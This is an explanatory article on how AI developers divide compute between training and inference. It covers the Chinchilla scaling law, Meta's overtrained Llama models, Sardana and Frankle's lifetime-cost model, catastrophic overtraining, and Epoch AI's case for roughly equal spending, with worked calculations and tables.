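# How AI developers should divide compute between training and inference

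## The Chinchilla rule and why Llama departed from it, 2022 to 2023

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Its developer pays for both training and inference. In training, the developer runs the program over an enormous body of text and adjusts the numbers inside it, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Inference means running the finished model to produce output such as an answer, a translation or a piece of code. A developer trains a given model once, but the cost of inference grows with every request. Both stages consist mostly of multiplications and additions, so both are measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The number of FLOP a job takes is its compute.

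Compute used in training can partly replace compute used in inference, and vice versa. A small model with a long training run can reach the same quality as a large model with a short one, taking more compute to train but less to run. In 2022 a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a rule for the best use of a given amount of training compute. Within a year Meta had departed from it to make its models cheaper to run. Several researchers have since tried to work out how a developer should divide its total compute between training and inference.

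### What a token costs

Language models process text as tokens, which are typically short words or parts of longer ones. N is the number of parameters in a model, and D is the number of tokens in its training run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the compute estimates that most later work uses.

To predict the next token, the model passes the text through its layers in what is called a forward pass. For each token, nearly every parameter multiplies one number, and the result is added to a running sum. With one multiplication and one addition per parameter, a model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP per token. Inference consists only of forward passes, so it takes about 2N FLOP for each token the model reads or writes.

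Training adds a backward pass. The training program compares the prediction with the token that actually came next, then works back through the layers to find how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, because each layer needs one set of derivatives for its own parameters and another for the layer beneath it. Together the two passes take about 2N + 4N = 6N operations per token, so a training run takes about 6ND. Training on a token therefore requires about three times as much compute as processing one during inference. A developer who trains a model on 1 trillion tokens will have used as much compute on inference as on training once the model has processed 3 trillion tokens for users.

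These are approximations. Kaplan and colleagues left out a term that grows with the length of the text the model is processing, because it was small for the models they studied. For a model whose layers are 4,096 numbers wide, like the smallest LLaMA below, that term would equal the 2N term at about 49,000 tokens. The approximation therefore works well for a short chat but poorly for a program that processes a large body of documents.

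### Where 20 tokens per parameter comes from

Kaplan and colleagues had also advised developers to put most of any increase in their training budget into a larger model and only a little into more data. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) overturned this advice. The team trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and recorded the loss of each. Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better, and researchers use it as a stand-in for quality. The team attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule,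 which sets how fast the adjustments to the parameters shrink during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made shorter training look less effective than it is.

Hoffmann and colleagues described their results with a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. Text is never fully predictable, so some loss would remain no matter how large the model or how long its training. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The team's fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because the exponents are so small, returns diminish quickly. Doubling the parameters reduces the second term by 21%, and doubling the tokens reduces the third by 18%.

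Now fix the training budget at C. Since C = 6ND, a larger model leaves room for fewer tokens, and the second term shrinks while the third grows. The loss is lowest where a 1% change in N moves the two terms by equal and opposite amounts, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Combined with the budget, this makes the best N proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are nearly equal, both exponents are about one half. A developer with 100 times the compute should then use ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, so the ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget.

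Two other methods in the same work showed the ratio most clearly. In the first, the team found the lowest loss that any of its training runs had reached at each level of compute. In the second, it set nine compute budgets, trained models of different sizes on each, and found the size that gave the lowest loss. The first method gives 205 billion tokens for a model of 10 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion for one of 67 billion, a little over 20 tokens per parameter in both cases. The second gives similar figures.

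The published formula does not agree with the rule of thumb. According to the team's own table, it gives 41 tokens per parameter at 10 billion parameters and 61 at 67 billion. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data on about 240 of the runs from a chart and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which imply a ratio of about 20. The results differed because the original fitting program had stopped too early, as members of the DeepMind team confirmed. The correction matters for anyone who builds on the formula, and it strengthens the rule of thumb because all three methods now agree.

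DeepMind also tested the rule at full scale by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of Gopher, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher had taken. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against 60.0% for Gopher. Researchers have since used "Chinchilla-optimal" to describe the model size and amount of data that give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, a ratio of roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

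The calculation leaves out the compute needed to run the model after training, so it gives the same result for a model that nobody will use as for one with a billion users. Hoffmann and colleagues did note that Chinchilla, being smaller, needed much less compute to run than Gopher, but this was a side benefit of optimizing training.

### Llama's case for smaller models

In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) at Meta wrote that Chinchilla's objective disregards the inference budget, which becomes critical once a developer serves a model at scale. They argued that, for a given level of performance, the preferred model is "not the fastest to train but the ...". A large model may be cheaper to train to that level, but a smaller one trained for longer will eventually be cheaper because inference costs less. They noted that DeepMind had recommended training a 10-billion-parameter model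 on about 200 billion tokens, whereas their own 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after 1 trillion.

Training a model past the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens for its size is now known as overtraining. The word suggests a mistake, though here it is a deliberate purchase, and the two cost formulas give its price. A model with 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens takes

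6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² FLOP

Under the 20-token rule, D = 20N, so training takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. Setting that equal to 4.2 × 10²² gives N ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁰, so the same compute could have trained a model of roughly 19 billion parameters on about 370 billion tokens. During inference, the larger model would use about 37 billion FLOP per token, while the smaller one uses 14 billion, or 37% as much.

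By choosing the smaller model, the developer accepts a slightly higher loss. With the coefficients of Besiroglu and colleagues, the loss formula gives 2.084 for the smaller model and 2.068 for the larger. The gap is small because loss rises slowly as a developer moves away from the optimum. To reach a loss of 2.084 at 20 tokens per parameter, a developer would need about 16 billion parameters and 315 billion tokens, and training would take 3.0 × 10²² FLOP. On these figures, Meta's choice took about 40% more training compute but cut the compute for each token served by more than half. The figures apply the formula a little beyond the range of its data. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* that the DeepMind team gathered its data at ratios up to about 100 tokens per parameter, and this model's ratio is 143.

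Touvron and colleagues did not estimate how many tokens users would put through the models, and without that estimate nobody can calculate whether 1 trillion training tokens was too many or too few. Sardana and colleagues later took up that calculation. The best-known LLaMA result is not good evidence for overtraining either. LLaMA 13B, which has 13 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of GPT-3's size, but GPT-3 had been trained on so little data that a model following the 20-token rule could be expected to beat it too. The 7B model was still improving at 1 trillion tokens, which is more direct evidence.

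Also, only the smaller models departed from the Chinchilla rule. Meta trained the 7B and 13B versions on 1 trillion tokens and the 33B and 65B versions on 1.4 trillion, so the largest had about 22 tokens per parameter, close to the Chinchilla ratio. Much of the saving in inference compute went to outside researchers, who would run the released models on their own machines. Touvron and colleagues emphasized that the 13B model could run on a single GPU.

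### How far released models have gone since

Later Llama models departed much further from the Chinchilla rule. Sardana and colleagues give 2 trillion training tokens for the Llama 2 family and 15 trillion for Llama 3. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) gives 6 trillion for OLMo 3 7B, an open model from 2025.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of the 20-token rule |
|---|---|---|---|
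| GPT-3 175B | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.09 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 |
| LLaMA 65B | 1.4 trillion | 22 | 1.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 143 | 7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 286 | 14 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15 trillion | 214 | 11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 94 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 6 trillion | 857 | 43 |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, write that Llama 2 7B had about 290 times the recommended ratio. It was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter, which is 14 times the recommended ratio. They make the same mistake with Google's Gemma 7B, giving 857 times when the correct multiple is 43.

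Llama 3 8B shows how far practice has moved from the Chinchilla rule. It is about a ninth the size of Chinchilla, but its training used more compute, about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that compute would have trained a model of about 77 billion parameters. A high ratio of tokens to parameters doesn't necessarily mean that the developer calculated it from expected use. Meta trained the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 on the same 15 trillion tokens, and a developer who trains a family of models on the same text will overtrain the smallest ones the most.

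Many recent models complicate the count because they don't use all their parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Its total parameters are all the numbers it stores, while its active parameters are those it uses on a given token. In the 6ND and 2N formulas, N is the active count, but memory depends on the total. Mixtral, the example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), uses only 13 billion parameters per token, but a server must hold all 47 billion in memory. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer model with 16 billion total parameters and 2.8 billion active ones, so its ratio of tokens to parameters is nearly six times higher if one counts only the active parameters. The active count itself depends on whether one includes the table that turns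 incoming tokens into numbers. The model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) has 3.3 billion active parameters without that table and 3.75 billion with it.

The broadest recent tally, in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026), covers 257 models whose developers reported both parameter and training token counts. Among dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models below 1 billion parameters (about 340 times the Chinchilla ratio of 20), 1,040 between 1 billion and 10 billion (about 52 times), and 210 between 10 billion and 100 billion (about 10 times). For mixture-of-experts models, the median was 1,640 tokens per active parameter, but comparing this figure with the Chinchilla ratio is less meaningful because Hoffmann and colleagues derived that ratio from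 dense models.

These medians combine generations of models, from 2023 models such as Llama 2 to 2026 models. They also count a token each time it is repeated, and many developers now repeat tokens because good text is scarce. Huang and colleagues find that each repeat is worth less than the last, so 1,040 tokens per parameter may improve a model less than the same number of fresh tokens would. The medians can include only developers who publish their figures. The companies with the strongest closed models generally do not, so only outside estimates exist for those models.

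## Sardana and Frankle's scaling law for lifetime use, 2023 to 2025

Touvron and colleagues argued for smaller models but didn't calculate how much use would justify them. Sardana and Frankle, of the AI company MosaicML, published that calculation in December 2023. In 2024 they published a fuller version with Jacob Portes and Sasha Doubov that included a test on 47 models.

### Fixing the quality and minimizing the total

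Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the training compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana and Frankle instead fixed the loss and looked for the least total compute for training and inference over the model's lifetime. In *How Long Should You Train Your Language Model?*, Sardana, Portes and Doubov argue that this is closer to how companies work, since a company usually has a standard that a model must meet before release.

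Let ℓ be the required loss and Q the inference demand, meaning all the tokens the model will read and write for its users. The developer chooses N and D to minimize

6ND + 2NQ

while keeping E + A/N^α + B/D^β equal to ℓ. The total is lowest when

αA/N^α = (βB/D^β) × (1 + Q/3D)

If Q is zero, this reduces to the Chinchilla condition. The added term, Q/3D, is the ratio of inference compute to training compute. As demand grows, the parameter term on the left has to grow relative to the data term, so the best model has fewer parameters and is trained on more data to make up for the lost quality.

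Unlike the Chinchilla problem, this one has no neat solution in powers of the budget. Eliminating N leaves an equation that contains D to the power −β, D to the power −β−1 and a constant, and no general formula isolates D for a value like β = 0.283. Sardana and colleagues therefore solve it numerically with Newton's method, which starts from a guess and repeatedly uses the slope of the curve to improve it.

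Suppose a developer wants the quality of a 13B Chinchilla-style model and expects 2 trillion tokens of inference demand. The original Chinchilla formula gives that model 577 billion training tokens, so it takes 4.5 × 10²² FLOP to train and 5.2 × 10²² to serve. A 7B model can reach the same loss with 2.1 times the data. It takes 5.2 × 10²² FLOP to train but only 2.8 × 10²² to serve. The total falls 17%, from 9.7 × 10²² to 8.0 × 10²² FLOP.

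| Inference demand | Chinchilla-style model | Replacement of equal loss | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion tokens | 1B on 27 billion tokens | 633M on 47 billion | 9% |
| 200 billion | 7B on 276 billion | 5.4B on 367 billion | 3% |
| 2 trillion | 13B on 577 billion | 7B on 1.2 trillion | 17% |
| 5 trillion | 30B on 1.56 trillion | 16.4B on 3.27 trillion | 16% |
| 10 trillion | 30B on 1.56 trillion | 13.6B on 4.4 trillion | 28% |
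| 10 trillion | 70B on 4.26 trillion | 41.6B on 7.92 trillion | 12% |

The saving depends on how inference demand compares with the amount of training data. Demand of ten trillion tokens justifies a big change to a model that would otherwise train on 1.56 trillion tokens, but a smaller change to one that would otherwise train on 4.26 trillion. When demand is far below the number of training tokens, the Chinchilla-style model is already close to the best choice.

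All these figures use the original coefficients, which give too many tokens per parameter. With the corrected coefficients of Besiroglu and colleagues, the 13B model needs only about 260 billion training tokens. At 2 trillion tokens of inference demand, its best replacement then has about 6.1 billion parameters and 740 billion training tokens, and the saving rises to 29%. The correction strengthens the case for a smaller model here because the 13B model's training run is shorter, so inference makes up a larger share of its total compute.

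### Can a developer know the demand?

The calculation requires a value for Q before training starts. Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, argue that the law is impractical because nobody can measure Q in advance. They instead set upper limits on model size, training data and response time, then minimize the loss within those limits. This method doesn't require a forecast, but it doesn't determine how much extra training a smaller model is worth.

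This objection is weaker than it seems because a wrong forecast usually wastes little compute. Suppose a developer trains the 7B model because it expects 2 trillion tokens of demand. If nobody uses the model, the developer has used 16% more compute than the 13B model would have taken. If demand turns out to be 10 trillion tokens, five times the forecast, the best choice would have been a model of about 4.5 billion parameters. The 7B model takes 16% more compute than that one, while the 13B model, which the developer would have trained without a forecast, takes 84% more.

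Sardana and colleagues also assume that demand depends only on quality, so two models with the same loss receive the same number of requests whatever their size. They concede in a footnote that a smaller model may attract more use because it responds faster. That extra demand would favor an even smaller model, so the assumption probably leads them to recommend models that are too large.

### From operations to dollars

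A developer pays for hardware by the hour, and a chip does much less arithmetic in an hour of inference than in an hour of training. The usual measure is utilization, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a program achieves. Sardana and colleagues assume 50% utilization in training, 50% in processing prompts and 1% in generating output. Utilization is so low during generation because the model produces output tokens one after another, and the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory for each one. When few requests are running at once, the chip's arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

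The calculation uses 2023 prices, at which the GPU used for inference costs $1.10 an hour and the one used for training costs $1.50. The developer also quantizes the model before serving it, storing its parameters as 8-bit integers, which doubles the chip's peak speed. The lower price and higher speed cut the cost of an operation to 37% of its cost in training, but the low utilization multiplies that by 50. An operation spent on writing output therefore costs about 18 times as much as one spent on training.

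Measuring in FLOP and measuring in dollars can give very different results. For a 70B Chinchilla-style model with 2 trillion tokens of inference demand, inference takes only 16% as much arithmetic as training, so changing the model's size would save little. The model uses just 1.3% more FLOP than the most efficient model of equal quality. In dollars, however, inference costs about twice as much as training, and the 70B model costs 36% more than the cheapest alternative.

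To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model while serving 1.5 billion requests, Sardana and colleagues recommend 16 billion parameters and 3.35 trillion training tokens, which cuts the cost by 17%. For 17.5 billion requests, they recommend 8.6 billion parameters and 12.1 trillion tokens, which cuts the cost from $10.8 million to $4.5 million. This second model would train on about 1,400 tokens per parameter, a ratio similar to that of Llama 3 8B.

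These large savings depend on the assumed 1% utilization. Sardana and colleagues take that figure from a source that reports utilization as low as 1%, and a developer that serves many requests together can do better. At 10%, by the same formula, the 70B model would cost only 2% to 3% more than the cheapest alternative. A developer therefore needs to know its own utilization before using the dollar version, and the FLOP version is more accurate for a busy service than for a quiet one.

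### Does the loss keep falling?

The recommended ratios are far above those at which Hoffmann and colleagues had trained models. To check whether models keep learning at such ratios, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, from 151 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. As the ratio increased, loss fell throughout that range and scores rose on a collection of about 50 tasks, including reading comprehension, general knowledge and arithmetic, although each further gain took many more tokens than the last.

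The most extreme ratios come from the smallest model, with 151M parameters, which had one run at 5,000 tokens per parameter and one at 10,000. The 367M model reached 1,000, the 749M and 2.5B models 500, and the 1.3B model 250. The 6B model had a single run, at 20. For models of the size that companies serve, the experiment therefore supports ratios in the hundreds. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) extended this evidence somewhat in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, finding that OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, was still improving at 3 trillion tokens, or about 3,000 per parameter.

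The experiment also showed that the formula, when fitted only to runs at ordinary ratios, overestimated how much extra data would help at extreme ones. A small model therefore needs more training than the formula predicts to match a large one, so the best model is somewhat larger, and the saving somewhat smaller, than the calculation suggests. Sardana and colleagues caution that the margins of error are wide with only 47 runs.

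Bian and colleagues found the same problem in a separate set of models. Their fit of the Chinchilla formula predicted the losses of larger models well when the data included a few overtrained models, all with 80 million parameters. Without those, its predictions for overtrained models were worse than guessing the average loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) applies a test for this weakness to 24 published designs, some of which used only one ratio of tokens to parameters.

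### How small can the model be?

Before Sardana and Frankle, Harm de Vries used the same formula to calculate how much extra training a smaller model needs. *Go smol or go home* (2023) put the "critical model size" at about 30% of the Chinchilla-optimal size. A model of that size needs about twice the training compute to reach the same loss, and the compute needed rises steeply for smaller models. De Vries warned against treating the critical size as "a hard threshold" and described it as a region of diminishing returns.

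After Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the coefficients, the blog Educating Silicon recalculated the curve. Small reductions in model size still require little extra compute, but large ones require considerably more than de Vries had estimated.

| Size, as a share of Chinchilla-optimal | Extra training compute, original coefficients | Extra training compute, corrected coefficients |
|---|---|---|
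| 75% | 2.8% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% | 26% |
| 30% | about 100% | 166% |
| 25% | 188% | 362% |

The formula does have a hard limit, further down. Unlimited data would remove the term B/D^β entirely, but A/N^α would remain, and it cannot exceed ℓ − E if the model is to reach the required loss. At the Chinchilla optimum the data term is α/β times the parameter term, so ℓ − E equals (1 + α/β) × A/N^α. Setting this equal to the parameter term of the smallest possible model gives

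N_min / N = (1 + α/β)^(−1/α)

With α = 0.336 and β = 0.283, the values used by both de Vries and Sardana et al., the result is 0.097, so no model smaller than about a tenth of the Chinchilla-optimal size can match the optimal model's loss, however long it trains. The corrected coefficients raise this minimum to 0.146, or about a seventh. Developers would stop shrinking models well before reaching it, since Educating Silicon finds that a model at 15% of the optimal size would need almost 600,000 times the training compute.

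A steadily falling loss is compatible with a floor, although Sardana and colleagues present their results as evidence against a saturation point. In the formula, more data always reduces a given model's loss, by ever smaller amounts, toward a limit set by the model's size. The corrected formula implies that the 151M model, at 10,000 tokens per parameter, should match a Chinchilla-optimal model of about 770 million parameters, and that no amount of further training would let it match one much larger than 1 billion. To test for the floor, a researcher would have to train a small model until it either matched a Chinchilla-optimal model more than seven times its size or clearly stopped getting closer to that model's loss.

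The dollar version of the formula recommends models close to de Vries's critical region. In the five cases Sardana and colleagues tabulate, the smaller replacement model has between 29% and 41% of the original's parameters. The formula is least reliable in this range because its recommendations there depend most on the value of extra data, and fits to ordinary training runs overestimate that value.

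### Equal loss, unequal models

Sardana and colleagues treat two models as equally good if they have the same loss after pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. But developers usually fine-tune a model before serving it, training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions or handles a particular kind of work. Springer and colleagues found that a heavily overtrained model can lose more in fine-tuning than it gained from the extra pretraining.

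Springer and colleagues took copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in its training and fine-tuned each one on the same instructions. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning but worse afterward, by about 2% on standard benchmarks and up to 3% on a test of following instructions. It then performed about as well as a copy trained on half as many tokens. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

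To find the cause, they trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, and beyond some point the growing damage outweighs the benefit of more pretraining data. Fine-tuning with smaller adjustments does less damage but may not teach the model its new task as well.

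The effect did not appear in a 7B OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the effect began at about 2,500 in the 1B model. If the effect depends on this ratio, the 7B model would have needed about 17 trillion tokens to show it, so the result is little evidence that a developer could train that far without seeing it.

How the developer ends pretraining also seems to matter. In most training runs, developers lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, toward the end. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this decay, more than the number of tokens, makes a model fragile. In SmolLM3-3B, an open model whose developers held the learning rate steady before lowering it, the damage from fine-tuning jumped when the decay began. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge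 that the evidence is a correlation. The decay also can't be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and those with more pretraining were still more fragile.

If the training method is part of the cause, developers can change it. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested a method designed to reach parameter values where small changes do little harm. They applied it to OLMo-2-1B for 50 billion tokens, after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining. Compared with the standard recipe, the model lost 31% less of its earlier ability when they fine-tuned it on mathematics, and 40% less when they quantized it to 4 bits. Each step of the method takes roughly twice the usual compute, but they used it for only a little over 1% of the training tokens.

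The quantization result matters for the dollar calculation, in which Sardana and colleagues assume that 8-bit storage doesn't reduce quality. If overtrained models tolerate compression less well, a developer may have to serve them at higher precision and give up part of the saving. Watts and colleagues tested 4 bits, a much harsher compression, so their figures don't show how much quality would be lost at 8 bits.

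### Equal size, unequal speed

The estimate of 2N FLOP per token also implies that all models of the same size cost the same to run. Bian and colleagues measured response times on a single GPU and found that models of the same size differed by a factor of up to 3.5. MiniCPM-1B was slower than Qwen2.5-14B, which has about 14 times as many parameters.

The difference comes from a model's shape. A GPU can do much of the arithmetic within one layer at once, but it has to finish each layer before it starts the next. Response time therefore rises in proportion to the number of layers, while widening the layers of a small model adds little time. Bian and colleagues added the ratio of width to depth to the Chinchilla loss formula and used the result to choose a design they call Morph-1B. It has 12 layers, each 3,072 numbers wide, while the conventional version has 24 layers, each 2,048 wide. Trained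 on the same 30 billion tokens, both averaged 52% on a set of benchmarks, but Morph-1B took 1.96 seconds to respond and the conventional version took 3.61.

For a developer concerned mainly with response time, changing the model's shape can therefore speed up responses as overtraining a smaller model would, without the extra training compute. It is less certain to save as much money. Bian and colleagues ran one request at a time, which suits a model on a user's own machine. A company's servers usually handle many requests together, so the cost per token depends on how many they can process at once. The largest model Bian and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, so they did not establish that wide, shallow designs stay accurate at the sizes most companies serve.

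## Epoch AI's argument for roughly equal spending, 2023 to 2025

Sardana and Frankle studied overtraining a smaller model, which is one way to trade training compute for inference compute. Developers can also use other methods, some of which use more inference to make up for less training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, examined how a developer able to use all of these methods should divide its compute, and concluded that training and inference should get roughly equal amounts.

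### Five techniques and their exchange rates

In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) measured how far each of several techniques can shift compute between training and inference without changing performance. They expressed these shifts in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten.

Overtraining can cut inference compute by up to 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs), a factor of five, in exchange for 1.2 OOMs of extra training compute, a factor of 16. Pruning, which removes the parameters that contribute least, saves about one OOM of inference compute for about one OOM of extra training compute. Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to explore possible continuations before choosing a move, trades 1.6 OOMs of training compute for 1.6 OOMs of inference compute, but the range over which this trade is possible shrinks suddenly to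 nothing as the program approaches perfect play.

In repeated sampling, the model attempts a problem many times and the user keeps the best attempt. The amount of inference needed to replace training depends on how easily an answer can be checked. If a computer can check it easily, for example by running tests on code, 6 orders of magnitude of extra inference can replace 3 orders of magnitude of training. If checking is hard, it takes 1.45 orders of magnitude of extra inference to replace one of training. Villalobos and Atkinson gave no figures for chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, because at the time users could only choose whether to ask for it.

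Epoch AI's rule of thumb was that each technique reduces either training or inference compute by about one order of magnitude while increasing the other by somewhat more than one. Savings from several techniques don't simply add up. Overtraining and pruning both shrink the model, so a developer can't get the full benefit of each, but overtraining and tree search combine well.

### Why the cheapest split is near equal

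In 2024, Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* turned this rule of thumb into a prediction about spending. Its starting point was that a training run and a year of inference at OpenAI seemed to take similar amounts of compute. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were then training models on roughly 10 trillion tokens. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference, so one training run was equivalent to about 30 trillion tokens of inference. That is close to OpenAI's yearly total, though the two figures could easily have differed by a factor of a thousand. The comparison is crude because it assumes one training run a year and a single model serving every request.

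Epoch AI's explanation starts with a developer who spends 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) on training and 100 on inference. If training with ten times the compute lets the developer serve the same users with a tenth of the inference compute, it can spend 10 zettaFLOP on each, reducing the total from 101 to 20.

For the general case, let T be training compute, I the inference compute over the model's lifetime, and r the exchange rate, meaning the number of OOMs of extra training needed to save one OOM of inference at the same performance. Dividing inference by 10^t then requires multiplying training by 10^(rt), and the total becomes

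T × 10^(rt) + I × 10^(−t)

If T and I are already the cheapest combination, this sum has its minimum at t = 0, so its slope there is zero. The slope is ln 10 × (rT − I), which gives

I / T = r

The same result follows from a small change. Cutting inference compute by 1% saves 0.01 × I and requires about r% more training compute, or 0.01 × rT. As long as the saving is larger than the added training compute, the developer should keep moving compute into training. A high r means training is a poor substitute for inference, so most of the compute stays in inference.

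Applying this to the ranges that Villalobos and Atkinson measured gives the following splits:

| Technique | Training (OOMs) | Inference (OOMs) | Average r | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 63% |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 | 50% |
| Repeated sampling, expensive check | 1 | 1.45 | 0.7 | 41% |
| Repeated sampling, cheap check | 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 33% |

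The best split would favor training or inference by more than ten to one only if r were below 0.1 or above 10, and no value in the table is close to either threshold. A moderate error also wastes little compute. Epoch AI considers a developer with an r of 0.5 who divides 300 zettaFLOP equally. The correct split, with two thirds in training, would reach the same performance with about 283 zettaFLOP, so the equal split wastes only 6%. By the same formula, when r is 1, a two-to-one split takes 6% more compute than an equal one to reach the same performance, and a ten-to-one split takes 74% more. By this argument, a developer has a strong reason to avoid a tenfold imbalance but little reason to correct a twofold one.

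The shares in the table are only illustrations, because the proof uses the exchange rate at the point the developer chooses, while the table gives averages over a whole range. Villalobos and Atkinson ended each range where the exchange became worse than six to one. An r of 6 would put 86% of compute in inference, and an r of one sixth would put 14% there. Epoch AI points out that the tradeoff needs to hold only near the developer's actual choice. The theorem therefore applies more widely, but predicting the split requires knowing r at that point.

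### The exchange rate in Sardana and Frankle's model

Sardana and Frankle's model makes it possible to calculate the local rate for overtraining. Suppose a developer makes a model 1% smaller and keeps its loss the same. By the Chinchilla formula, the number of training tokens must rise by a percentage equal to (αA/N^α) / (βB/D^β). Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so it rises by that percentage minus one. Inference compute falls by 1%. The exchange rate is therefore

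r = (αA/N^α) / (βB/D^β) − 1

The condition for the lowest total compute in their model rearranges to this expression for I/T, because both arguments minimize the same sum. But r now varies with model size. It is zero at the Chinchilla optimum, so the first small reduction in model size requires almost no extra training compute. It rises as the model shrinks and grows without limit as the model approaches the smallest size that can reach the required loss. Expected demand determines how much the developer should shrink the model, so it also determines the split between training and inference compute.

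The 13B model and its 7B replacement show why an equal split isn't evidence of a good choice. At 2 trillion tokens of demand, the 13B model would use 54% of its compute on inference, which is close to an equal split, but its r is zero, so the developer can still save compute by overtraining. After the switch to 7B, training takes about two thirds of the total. In every worked example that Sardana and colleagues give for this method, the replacement model uses more compute for training than for inference, which takes about 9% to 43% of the total.

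These figures again depend on the original Chinchilla coefficients. With the corrected ones, inference takes 47% of compute in the 2-trillion-token example, close to Epoch AI's prediction. The next table also uses the corrected coefficients. It shows the best model at other levels of demand, with quality fixed at that of the 13B Chinchilla-style model.

| Inference demand | Best model size | Training tokens | r | Inference share |
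|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 trillion tokens | 9.0B | 0.4 trillion | 0.33 | 25% |
| 2.4 trillion | 5.8B | 0.8 trillion | 1 | 50% |
| 30 trillion | 3.5B | 3.3 trillion | 3 | 75% |
| 780 trillion | 2.5B | 29 trillion | 9 | 90% |

Demand rises about 75-fold from the first row to the third, but neither training nor inference gets more than three times as much compute as the other. This supports rough parity over a wide range of demand, but not for the reason Epoch AI gave. The exchange rate changes with demand, but slowly. At very high demand, inference dominates because the model can hardly get any smaller. The last row is an extrapolation, since it implies more than 11,000 tokens per parameter.

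The table also covers only overtraining. A developer who has pushed r to 3 by overtraining would do better to prune the model if pruning still has an r of 1. If the techniques work well together, having several available should therefore keep the split closer to equal than the lower rows suggest.

### Evidence from newer models

Villalobos and Atkinson made their estimates before the current generation of models. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked the exchange rate between training and inference compute against recent models. He compared how many tokens models with different amounts of training compute used to reach a given score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP used 111,300 tokens, and those trained with a tenth as much used 1.6 million.

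Ruiloba Portilla puts the gap at 1.4 OOMs, but 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,300, which is 1.16 OOMs. The comparison also counts tokens rather than compute, and smaller models use less compute per token, so the gap in inference compute depends on the sizes of the models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters. If the active parameters of the two groups also differed by a factor of 1.4, the gap in inference compute would be about 1.0 OOM and r would be about 1. If developers had followed the Chinchilla rule, the less-trained models would be about a third the size of the others, the gap would shrink to 0.66 OOM, and r would be 1.5. If they had trained every model on the same amount of text, the less-trained models would be a tenth the size and r would be about 6.

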